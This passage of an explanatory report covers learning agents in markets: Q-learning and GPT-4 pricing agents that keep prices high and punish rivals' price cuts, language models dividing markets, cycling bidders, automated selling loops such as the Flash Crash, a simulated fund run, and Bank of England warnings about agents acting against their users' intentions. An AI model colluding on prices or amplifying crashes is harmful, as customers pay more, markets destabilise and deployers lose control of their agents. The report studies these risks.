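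Price caps limit how much a plant like A can charge, but caps are usually far above normal prices. Some operators, mainly in the United States, also replace a plant's offer with an estimate of its cost when a full line leaves customers dependent on that plant. In the two-node example, that would bring the price back to 20 even if A's agent had learned to ask for 100. The method is less reliable for batteries because the operator has to estimate what the stored energy could earn later.

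Australia prohibits false or misleading bids, but bidders may change their offers based on their own expectations, even unreasonable ones. In JEC's *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026), consumer advocates complain that no one can tell whether a generator had a legitimate reason for a change or only wanted more profit. The Australian Energy Regulator must also report publicly on every interval in which the price exceeds $5,000 per MWh, according to RenewEconomy. This reporting would expose an agent that causes such spikes, but it would probably miss the withholding that Eschenbaum measured, which raised prices by an average of $2.70.

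Physical safeguards protect against faulty controllers as well as broken equipment. Relays disconnect overloaded lines whatever an agent commands, and operators keep enough spare capacity to survive the sudden loss of any one large plant or line. That margin easily covers one badly controlled battery, but hundreds of batteries running the same software could exceed it if they all made the same mistake at once.

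## Collusive prices and bids that no one programmed

In the two-node grid, plants A and B could both ask for the maximum price and split the sales, but only if each had learned that undercutting leads to worse results later. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Customers then pay more, or the seller receives less if the colluders are bidders in an auction. Learning agents can reach this outcome because they have learned to punish price cuts, or because errors in their learning keep them from discovering that a price cut would be profitable.

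### A price cut that doesn't pay

Suppose two shops, A and B, sell the same product, which costs them nothing, to 100 customers a day. All the customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop can charge 10 or 6. The table gives shop A's daily profit first.

| | B charges 10 | B charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 10** | 500, 500 | 0, 600 |
| **A charges 6** | 600, 0 | 300, 300 |

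Charging 6 earns a shop more that day whatever the other shop does, so in the one-shot equilibrium both charge 6.

Now suppose both shops charge 10 if their prices were equal the day before, and 6 if they were not. They then charge 10 every day. If A cuts its price to 6 for a day, it earns 600 instead of 500. The next day both charge 6 and earn 300 each, and the day after that they return to 10. A gains 100 on the first day and loses 200 on the second, so the cut pays only if A values profit tomorrow less than half as much as the same profit today.

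A Q-learner that takes yesterday's prices as input can learn this by trial and error. With a discount factor of 0.9, charging 10 forever is worth $500/(1-0.9) = 5{,}000$. Cutting the price once is worth $600 + 0.9 \times 300 + 0.81 \times 5{,}000 = 4{,}920$. If its estimates reach these values, the agent keeps its price at 10, and customers pay 1,000 a day instead of 600.

But charging 6 every day is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Researchers can't tell from theory which of the two equilibria a pair of learners will reach, so they have turned to simulations.

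### Sellers that learn to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known simulation. Two Q-learning sellers offered similar but not identical products and chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the one-shot equilibrium to slightly above the monopoly price. Each seller remembered both prices from the previous period, so it had 225 possible situations and 3,375 values to learn. The sellers first chose prices at random, then experimented less over time. A session ended once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

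Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit in the one-shot equilibrium and $\pi^M$ the profit if the sellers acted as one monopolist. They tried 10,000 combinations of step size and speed at which experimentation faded, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average gain was always between 70% and 90%.

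To find out why neither seller undercut the other, researchers forced one seller in trained pairs to cut its price for a single period. The other seller responded by cutting its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. For example, a rival charging 1.78 dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whether the forced cut was large or small. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced that seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4%.

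After a small forced price cut, both sellers went on to charge even less than the forced price. This is good evidence of punishment, because a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not cut prices further. The sellers also priced nearly competitively when punishment could not work. Without memory, they made only modest extra profits. When future profits were heavily discounted (a discount factor of 0.35), the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the gaps between the 15 available prices.

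The result held under many changes to the market. The gain was 64% with three sellers, 56% with four, and about 70% when demand fluctuated strongly. A competitor that entered and left at random weakened collusion most, reducing the gain to below 60% and making the punishments milder. But Calvano and colleagues mostly varied these conditions one at a time. They also left out lasting cost changes that affect only one seller. Such changes would make it hard for a rival to tell a justified price cut from an attempt to steal customers.

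### Years of training

The most serious objection to these results is how long the sellers take to learn. With settings in the middle of the tested range, they needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If they changed prices every five minutes, that would take eight years. Prices start to rise much earlier, but the gain is small at first.

As with the simulated generators, training in advance would help only if what the sellers learned carried over to real competitors. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination was specific to the old partner. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance would therefore shorten the time sellers need to learn to coordinate with new competitors, but not eliminate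 it. However, the new partners in this test were all Q-learners trained in the same way.

A rival could also exploit a Q-learner during training by steering its estimates, much as an optimizer steers the totals of a mean-based learner. The trained sellers left little to exploit, since each one's strategy usually earned within 0.5% of the best response to the other's, but that test didn't cover the training period. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites the long training and the risk of exploitation as reasons companies may be reluctant to use such algorithms.

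### High profits from learning errors

Two sellers can also keep prices high because neither has learned that undercutting would be more profitable. Suppose both shops run identical copies of a program that has no random element. The copies always set the same price, so each shop earns 500 when both charge 10 and 300 when both charge 6. Neither ever undercuts the other, so neither learns that doing so would earn it 600, and both settle on 10. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, credit this explanation to a 2021 study by Hansen, Misra and Pai. The battery fleets that stopped experimenting too early made a related mistake.

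Such errors can persist in auctions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two Q-learners bidding for an item worth 1 to each. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and had no memory of past auctions beyond their estimates of what each bid was worth. In equilibrium, both should bid 0.95 in first-price and second-price auctions alike. After a million auctions, average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions but only 0.24 in first-price auctions.

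Neither bidder could punish the other. Bids stayed low because a Q-learner updates only its estimate for the bid it has just used. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One then discovers that a bid of 0.35 wins every time and earns 0.65. The other starts losing, tries different bids and also ends up at 0.35, where each earns only 0.325. Their old estimates for 0.30 are still higher than that, so both drift back towards 0.30.

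In a second-price auction, a bidder that outbids a rival at 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. A bidder that has raised its bid therefore gains nothing by lowering it again to just above the rival's. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added an artificial pull towards lower bids, revenue fell in second-price auctions too, which supports this explanation.

In a further run of 100 million auctions, the bidders never stopped experimenting, and first-price bids still kept cycling among low values instead of rising to 0.95. Fading experimentation therefore can't be the only cause of the low bids, though it may have been the only cause of the battery fleets' behavior.

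The auctioneer can correct the error by telling bidders, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. A bidder at 0.35 then learns that 0.30 would have lost, so it lowers its estimate for that bid and doesn't return to it. In simulations where bidders used this information to update their estimates for every possible bid, their bids ended up close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display auctions to the first-price format. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders that remember past auctions might use the information to monitor and punish one another.

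The results depend heavily on how the bidders learn. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* stresses that the low first-price revenue comes from specific versions of Q-learning with identical bidders. Kolumbus and Nisan's multiplicative-weights agents produced the opposite ranking, with prices too low in second-price auctions and roughly competitive in first-price ones. Those agents update their estimates for every bid, as Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders did once they knew the lowest winning bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz also cite a similar result for sellers, whose prices fell to cost when they updated their estimates for every price but stayed high when they updated only the estimate for the price they had charged. An auctioneer therefore can't choose the safer format without knowing how its bidders learn.

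Adding a third bidder made collusive low bids harder to sustain, but they returned when the bidders gave more weight to the future.

### Traders who hold back

Speculators who know what a share is worth face the same temptation as the two shops. Suppose two speculators know that a share trading at 100 is worth 102. Every 1,000 shares they buy in total raises the price they both pay by 1.

If each speculator buys 500 shares, the price rises to 101 and each makes 500. Either could make about 560 by buying 750 shares while the other still buys 500. In the one-shot equilibrium, each buys about 667 shares, the price reaches 101.33 and each makes about 444. When the speculators buy less than this, the traders on the other side lose more in total, and the price reflects less of what the speculators know.

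In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed speculators in a market model with reinforcement-learning algorithms. The algorithms did not communicate, but they sustained profits above the competitive level through both kinds of mechanism.

When many investors trade without regard to information and random orders disturb prices little, the algorithms learn price triggers, the thresholds beyond which they punish aggressive trading. Dou and colleagues attribute the extra profits under other conditions to what they call over-pruning bias. Suppose aggressive trading earns 6 on average, with large swings, while cautious trading always earns 5. After a run of bad luck, an algorithm's estimate for aggressive trading drops below 5, and it rarely tries that strategy again. After a run of good luck, the algorithm keeps trading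 aggressively, so its estimate corrects itself. Noise therefore pushes the algorithms towards caution, which raises profits for all of them.

Whether this counts as collusion is disputed. Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper itself says there is no agreement, communication or intent. Economists use the word more broadly. Calvano and colleagues require a system of rewards and punishments that makes it worthwhile to keep prices high, which would include the price triggers and exclude over-pruning. Fish and colleagues' definition is wider still and covers any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to.

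The people who pay lose the same amount however collusion is defined, but the cause affects how long the high profits are likely to last. Calvano and colleagues argue that companies would soon drop an algorithm that fails badly at maximizing profit. A trading firm that corrected over-pruning could trade more aggressively and earn more until the others caught up. But if rivals punish aggressive trading, correcting a single algorithm's estimates would not help it, because holding back is already close to its best response.

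### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that high prices can last even if neither seller has learned to punish and neither is making a mistake. In their model, two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1 and always chooses the lower price. Prices come in $k \geq 20$ equal steps. The one-shot equilibrium price is at most $2/k$, which is close to zero when the steps are small.

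Suppose seller 1 uses a no-regret algorithm, while seller 2 picks a random price between 0 and 1 every day. If seller 1 charges $p$, it makes the sale with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average. The best price is 1/2, which earns 1/4, and the algorithm will settle there. Seller 2 then makes the sale when its price is below 1/2, which happens on half of all days. Its average price on those days is 1/4, so it earns an average of 1/8 a day. The buyer pays an average of 3/8, and seller 2 never reacts to seller 1.

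The theorem applies when seller 1 uses any no-regret algorithm and seller 2 uses any strategy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. Both sellers then earn a share of the monopoly profit that doesn't shrink to zero as the price steps get smaller. A version of the result also holds when the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, if customers are sensitive enough to price.

The proof guarantees only a tiny share of the monopoly profit, about 1% for seller 2 and far less for seller 1. Numerical calculations with up to 200 price steps suggest a much larger effect. If seller 2 uses the best fixed lottery over prices, the buyer pays about 0.74 on average, and the sellers split the money equally. The lottery makes nearly all prices above 0.37 about equally good for seller 1, but one near the top is slightly better. Seller 1 therefore charges almost 1 and makes the sale on about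 37% of days, while seller 2 undercuts it on the rest.

The result holds even if seller 1 has no swap regret. The two strategies then form an approximate Nash equilibrium among all possible algorithms, so neither seller could gain a meaningful amount per round by switching algorithms. But the result fails if both sellers have no swap regret, because the average price then becomes competitive, as shown by earlier proofs that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite. Seller 2 has a great deal of regret. It earns 1/8 a day by pricing randomly, although a fixed price just under 1/2 would have earned almost 1/2 against the prices seller 1 actually charged. Seller 2 couldn't have collected that money, because seller 1 would have learned to undercut the fixed price.

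One could call this reaction a threat, since it keeps seller 2 from competing harder, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues count only threats that an algorithm explicitly encodes. Seller 1's rule is an ordinary learning algorithm that any company might use without thinking about its rival.

Prices also become competitive if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms, such as multiplicative weights. The proof allows this to take more than $10^{78}$ rounds with only 20 possible prices, so it can't be used to predict how soon a real market would reach competitive prices. The model also assumes only two sellers, a buyer who purchases the same amount at any price up to 1, and that each seller sees the probabilities behind the other's prices. Real customers buy less when prices rise, and a competitor's website shows only the price.

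### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices in a market without long training there, so it avoids the main practical objection to Q-learning. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that plain-language instructions let the same model work in many markets.

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Two copies set prices for 300 periods. Each received its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself in the previous period. The researchers instructed each copy to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or retaliation or revealing that the competitor was also a program.

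The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets, but they were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. The reminder about sales added no new information, because models given the first set also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

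The models behaved as if they were rewarding and punishing each other. When one cut its price, the other tended to respond with lower prices for several periods. Of more than 88,000 sentences in the models' notes, 239 mentioned price wars, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because so few sentences mentioned price wars, the count is weak evidence of how often the fear of one affected a decision.

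Fish and colleagues therefore tested the effect of such notes by rewinding the experiment to an early period, replacing a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and letting it choose again. The model set substantially higher prices than before. This shows that the notes influence prices, but it is weaker evidence that fear of retaliation is the reason. The inserted sentences also told the model to avoid large price drops or constant undercutting, and it may simply have followed that advice.

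GPT-4 is now an old model, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. They also hold with random noise, unequal demand and sellers that use different pricing agents, and the researchers found similar behaviour in first-price auctions. However, the experiments involve only a few sellers in a simple market, and they don't show how the models would fare against a competitor that deliberately exploits them.

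*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models can also divide markets between them when they act for companies that sell several products and choose how much of each to supply. Suppose there are two products, each selling at 12 minus the total quantity supplied, with no production costs. If two companies compete in both markets, each supplies 4 units of each product, both products sell at 4, and each company earns 32. If each company instead supplies 6 units of a different product and none of the other, the prices rise to 6 and each earns 36. Either company could earn another 9 by entering the other's market with 3 units, so the arrangement lasts only if both hold back.

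### Petrol stations and other real markets

Automated pricing was common before language models. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Fish and colleagues report that Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu and several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted pricing tools that use generative AI.

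The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Banchio and Skrzypacz cite Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, who found that stations' profit margins rose after they adopted pricing algorithms. The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed with each other, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

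That pattern is hard to explain by better demand forecasts, which should also have helped stations with no competitors. It suggests that the software weakened competition, but the researchers could not examine the programs to find out how. Programs that learned to punish price cuts would fit the pattern, but so would a fixed rule that matches every cut within minutes, since it gives rivals little reason to cut prices.

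Evidence from other industries is less specific. Fish and colleagues cite research from 2026 which found that companies that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, but companies whose markups were already growing may have been more likely to adopt it. Gary Gensler raised similar concerns about trading when he chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and pointed to signs of cooperation between machines in high-frequency markets. Petrol stations are easier to study than anonymous trading because their prices are public and researchers can compare local markets before and after pricing software arrived.

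## Cycles, herding and crashes when many agents adapt at once

Collusive prices are at least steady. But even without a manipulator, learning agents can keep adjusting to one another without ever settling down, or react to bad news in the same way and turn a small fall in prices into a crash.

### Learners that circle an equilibrium

In matching pennies with a stake of 1, the matcher wins 1 from the rival when their coins agree and loses 1 when they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. In this example, both players use multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.5, updating on what heads and tails would have earned on average against the other's current probabilities. The matcher starts at 60% heads and the rival at 50%.

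In the first round, the rival's average payoff would have been -0.2 from heads and 0.2 from tails. The rival multiplies its weights for heads and tails by $e^{-0.1}$ and $e^{0.1}$, which lowers its probability of heads to 45%. The matcher's two options did equally well, so its probability of heads stays at 60%. In the second round, tails does better for the matcher too, because the rival now favours tails.

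| Round | Matcher's probability of heads | Rival's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 58% | 40% |
| 8 | 30% | 51% |
| 15 | 84% | 53% |
| 24 | 4% | 56% |
| 35 | 99% | 50% |

The matcher tries to make the same choice as its rival, while the rival tries to choose differently. Each responds to the other's strategy from the previous round, so it reverses direction slightly too late and the swings get wider.

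The averages swing much less. Over the first 34 rounds, the matcher averages 50% heads and the rival 57%. After 1,000 rounds, both averages are within three percentage points of 50%, but by then each player shows the same side more than 80 times in a row before switching. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't stop it.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that play moves away from equilibrium in this way in every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses all the actions. The result also holds for other Follow-the-Regularized-Leader rules, and for players whose step sizes differ or shrink over time. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) shows that with infinitely small steps, play loops instead of spiraling outward and keeps returning close to where it started.

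Some of these systems are also chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019), Cheung and Piliouras proved this for the running payoff totals of multiplicative-weights learners with a fixed step size in zero-sum games. So an observer who knows both update rules exactly but the totals only approximately cannot predict the players' moves far ahead.

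Outside zero-sum games, a small change to the learning rule can determine whether play converges. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) studied congestion games, in which an action costs more when more players choose it, as when several batteries sell in the same hour. One version of multiplicative weights multiplies an action's weight by $1-\epsilon c$, where $c$ is the action's cost, and converges to an equilibrium. Another multiplies the weight by $(1-\epsilon)^c$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a cost of 2, the factors are nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.81. But the second rule can produce cycles or chaos even with two players and two actions.

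Galla and Farmer (2013) simulated learners in randomly generated games with many actions. Chaos was common when one player's gain tended to be the other's loss and the learners had long memories. Learners that forgot quickly tended to settle on fixed strategies.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game if each player adjusts smoothly and without regard to the other players' payoffs. Some modified rules do settle in zero-sum games. These include "optimistic" versions of multiplicative weights, which count the latest result twice and subtract the one before it.

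Most of these theorems assume a game that never changes and players who see what every action would have earned. They show that learning doesn't guarantee stability, but not how often real markets cycle. Cycling may barely affect an advertiser who cares about its average cost per click, but it does more harm on a power grid, where supply has to match demand at every moment.

### Bids that climbed and collapsed

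The clearest field example comes from early search advertising. Overture, which later became part of Yahoo, sold ad positions next to search results to the highest bidders and originally charged each advertiser its own bid for every click. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, and many used software to do it.

Suppose a click is worth $1 to each of two advertisers. The top position brings 100 clicks a day and the lower one 50, and the minimum bid is $0.10. An advertiser in the lower position pays the minimum and earns $45 a day. It then bids $0.11 to take the top position, which almost doubles its earnings. Its rival bids $0.12, and the bids climb a cent at a time.

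At $0.55, the top position also earns $45. Once an advertiser would have to bid more than that to regain the top position, it does better by dropping back to $0.10. Its rival no longer needs to bid $0.55 and cuts its bid to $0.11, and the bids start climbing again. No pair of fixed bids is stable, because the leader always wants to pay less and the follower wants to overtake a low bid.

*Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) reports this pattern in bids for Overture's 1,000 most popular search terms from June 2002 to June 2003. On a graph, the leading bids form a sawtooth, with a series of small increases followed by a sudden drop. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimate that Overture might have earned more if it could have prevented this behaviour. They also found that strategic bidding had not disappeared from either Overture or Google in later years.

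To produce the cycle, each program only had to respond to the other's latest bid, without running totals or a neural network. The data are therefore good evidence that automated bidders can cycle in a real market, but they don't test the theorems about multiplicative weights.

### A price fall that feeds itself

Bidding programs on Overture pushed against each other. Trading programs can do more damage when they all push the same way.

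Suppose a share trades at 100, and selling 10,000 shares lowers its price by 1. Several funds use similar software to limit their losses. For every 1 the price fell in the last minute, the funds together sell 8,000 shares. An outsider now sells 10,000 shares for unrelated reasons.

If the market could always absorb shares equally well, the price would fall by 1, then 0.80, then 0.64, and never by more than 5 in total. But market makers, who buy much of what the funds sell, become cautious when prices drop. Suppose they withdraw a tenth of their remaining orders each minute.

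| Minute | Sales needed to lower the price by 1 | Shares sold | Price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 8,000 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 7,111 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 7,290 | 7,023 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 6,561 | 7,707 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 5,905 | 9,398 | 1.59 |
| 7 | 5,314 | 12,732 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 4,783 | 19,166 | 4.01 |

The price fall seems to be fading in the first three minutes. From the fourth minute, selling fewer than 8,000 shares is enough to lower the price by 1, so each fall causes a larger one. After eight minutes, the price is down by 12.9.

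If half of these funds used software that ignored short-term price falls, the others would sell only 4,000 shares for each fall of 1. After eight minutes, the price would be down by about 2 and falling by only 0.03 a minute. Each fund's rule might pass any test run on it alone, because the danger depends on how many other funds use a similar rule.

The staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission described a loop like this in their report on the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Their account begins with a large investor selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor set its program to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale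 of this size had taken the same investor more than five hours.

High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then tried to sell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The selling program responded to the heavy volume by selling faster, as if the market could absorb more. Meanwhile, other buyers withdrew, and waiting buy orders fell to less than 1% of their level that morning. The futures lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes and began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

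The selling program followed a simple formula that worked when volume reflected genuine demand and failed when other programs produced the volume. None of these programs had to learn anything that afternoon for the crash to happen. CME, which ran the futures exchange, disputed the official account's emphasis on a single seller. US prosecutors later charged a trader with spoofing that had contributed to the crash, but the feedback loop in the official account does not depend on his trades.

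Such loops still occur, on a smaller scale. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) reports that AI-related shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections, and that some hedge funds amplified the fall by selling to reduce their borrowing. It also reports that leveraged exchange-traded funds in South Korea amplified falls in share prices. A fund that promises twice the market's daily return holds shares worth 200 for every 100 its investors own. If the market falls by 10%, the shares are worth 180 and the investors have 80 left, so the fund must sell 20 to bring its holdings back to twice the investors' money. All such funds must sell on the same day, and they sell more when the market falls further.

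### A run on a simulated fund

Whether AI investors would join such a rush may depend on how they make decisions. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared Q-learning and language-model investors in the same simulated investment fund.

The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose whether to redeem their share early. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so early redemptions hurt those who stay. If $W$ investors redeem, staying pays

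$$2\theta \cdot \frac{50 - 1.25\,W}{50 - W},$$

where $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing.

If $\theta$ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody redeems, exactly 1 when 20 others redeem, and 0.79 when all 29 others do. An investor should stay if it expects most of the others to stay, and redeem if it expects a rush. Whatever the others do, redeeming is better when $\theta$ is below 0.5 and staying is better when it is above about 0.77.

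The researchers trained 30 Q-learners over 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The learners experimented less as training went on. For the language-model version, they sent the rules to DeepSeek's R1 model in 30 separate requests, with the randomness of its answers set to zero, and repeated this three times. The language-model investors had no practice rounds.

| Conditions | Q-learners | Language-model investors |
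|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees $\theta$ | All switch from redeeming to staying at about 0.56 | Split between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| The fund can also default | Nearly all redeem, even above 0.77 | Almost unchanged |
| Each sees $\theta$ with a different error | Too many redeem when errors are large, but some stay | Most follow a common threshold |

In the second row, staying pays out with probability $\theta$ and otherwise pays nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so a risk-neutral investor should behave the same way. The language-model investors calculated the average and did so.

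The Q-learners had to learn the average from experience. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. With the experiment's step size of 0.1, each default reduces the learner's estimate by a tenth. Five in a row take it from 1.6 to about 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. That happens about once in 3,000 tries, but the training was long enough for it to happen repeatedly. Afterwards, the learner rarely tries staying again. A default also simultaneously hits every investor who stayed, and each one who then leaves lowers the payoff for the rest.

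Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. The same bias made the speculators in Dou and colleagues' study trade cautiously, which raised their profits. In the fund, it made the investors poorer and caused a run on sound investments.

The language-model investors had a different difficulty, which was predicting each other's choices. At $\theta = 0.55$, staying pays if no more than 13 others redeem, and they calculated this limit almost exactly. But some assumed that everyone would cooperate and stayed, while others expected a 50-50 split or planned for the worst and redeemed. The instructions included no guidance on what to expect from the other investors, and tiny numerical differences between requests were enough to make identical copies choose differently.

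Giving each copy its own slightly wrong reading of $\theta$ made the copies reason more alike. Each now assumed that every other copy would redeem if its reading fell below some threshold, and calculated that threshold. With errors of up to 0.05 and a true $\theta$ of 0.55, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed, because their readings differed.

The experiment is a fair test of how two kinds of program handle the same problem, but it favoured the language model. The prompt contained the payoff formula, which real investors never have, so the model didn't have to learn through losses. A version of the prompt without the financial context gave similar results. All the language-model investors were copies of one model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would be easier or harder to predict.

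### Do shared models make traders act alike?

Many companies build their software on the same few large language models. Regulators worry that this will create a monoculture, in which independent traders make the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose 100 traders read an ambiguous announcement, and each has a 10% chance of deciding to sell. If they decide independently, about 10 sell, and 20 or more do so only about once in 500 announcements. If they all copy the same model's output, all 100 sell after about one announcement in ten, and none sell after the others. Both markets average 10 sellers per announcement, but only the second has regular crashes.

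In the CNA commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist who built a trading bot argues that this is already happening on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where AI agents reportedly run more than 30% of accounts, nearly all on the same few models. The hydrologist imagines thousands of agents misreading a country's budget together and causing a debt crisis, but doesn't measure whether the bots on Polymarket trade alike.

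*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that models share blind spots. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. Switching to another company's model may therefore add less variety than it seems to. But trades, unlike test questions, often have no right answer, so models that make the same errors on a test won't necessarily make the same trades.

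In the ECB experiment, by contrast, identical prompts and a shared model were not enough to produce a herd, since the 30 copies of R1 sometimes disagreed. The simple Q-learners had no shared training data from the outside world, but they moved in unison because they had learned from the same events.

Hansen and Lee (2025) also found less herding than expected in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They ran a classic laboratory experiment on language models, in which each trader has some private information and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own information than people had, so they followed the crowd less. However, they could be led to herd in situations where following others was the better choice, when their instructions explicitly guided them towards maximizing profit.

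These experiments suggest that shared information matters at least as much as a shared model. The copies of R1 reasoned alike but acted differently when they had different readings of $\theta$. Traders in a calm market have different clients, holdings and research, which might also keep their agents from acting alike. In a crisis, they all see the same headline and the same falling price. Common software built on top of the model can also make its users act alike, as the Australian batteries' bidding programs did. Researchers cannot yet test these explanations on live trading because they lack data on which traders use which models.

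### The Bank of England's assessments

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, considered the question several times in 2026. In March, it found little evidence that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would pose systemic risk, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*. Firms rarely used such AI for core trading and investment decisions, partly because they considered it too hard to interpret and predict.

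The committee expected the risk to grow as firms expanded their use of AI. It also noted that a firm's own incentives may not be enough to protect the market. A firm that deploys a trading agent keeps the profits, but other firms bear most of the cost if the agent makes prices more likely to move sharply. The committee asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, to examine agents in payments and financial markets.

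Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, spoke about the danger of herding in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to a conference of central bankers in June. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* quotes her as saying that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. In April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden had rejected MPs' accusation that the Bank was waiting to see what happened.

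In its November record, the committee puts more weight on how agents behave in groups. The Bank of England says recent incidents show a growing risk of agents, alone or together, acting against their developers' and users' intentions. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

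A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October gives some idea of how widely firms use agents. Business Quarter reports that, of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, so they don't show how many of the agents trade.

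In a 2024 speech quoted in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep*, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the committee, worried that trading algorithms based on neural networks could make markets "more brittle and highly correlated". Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, though he named herding as a possible systemic risk.

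He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech to a workshop on quantitative finance (Bank of England, *Speeches*). Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned of three dangers from autonomous trading agents: collusion, greater volatility and a reduced supply of liquidity. Simulations support the concern about collusion, and the Flash Crash showed how quickly liquidity can disappear. But Hall was warning about what such agents could do, which doesn't contradict the committee's view that their present use is limited.

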